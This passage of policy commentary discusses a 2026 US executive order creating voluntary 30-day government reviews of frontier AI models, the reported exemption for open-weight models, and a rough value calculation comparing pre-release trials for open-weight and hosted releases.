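President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gives some American models a trial stage through voluntary testing. The review window is 30 days, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August, Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the administration expected only the makers of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities to submit them for review, and that open-weight models from US companies would be exempt.

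MacCarthy reads the exemption as covering Chinese open models as well. It is hard to be sure, because the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not establish at that time.

If the reports are right, the government is reviewing the models for which later corrections could most easily take the place of a review. In the calculation, a trial added 7.5 to the value of releasing open weights and 0.1 to the value of a hosted release. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the administration, since the best closed models are more capable than the best open ones and could do more damage. But the harm from a dangerous hosted model would have to be about five times as large before a trial was worth as much for it as for the open-weight model in the example.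 With open models only months behind, an exemption based on capability would be easier to defend than one based on whether people can download the weights.
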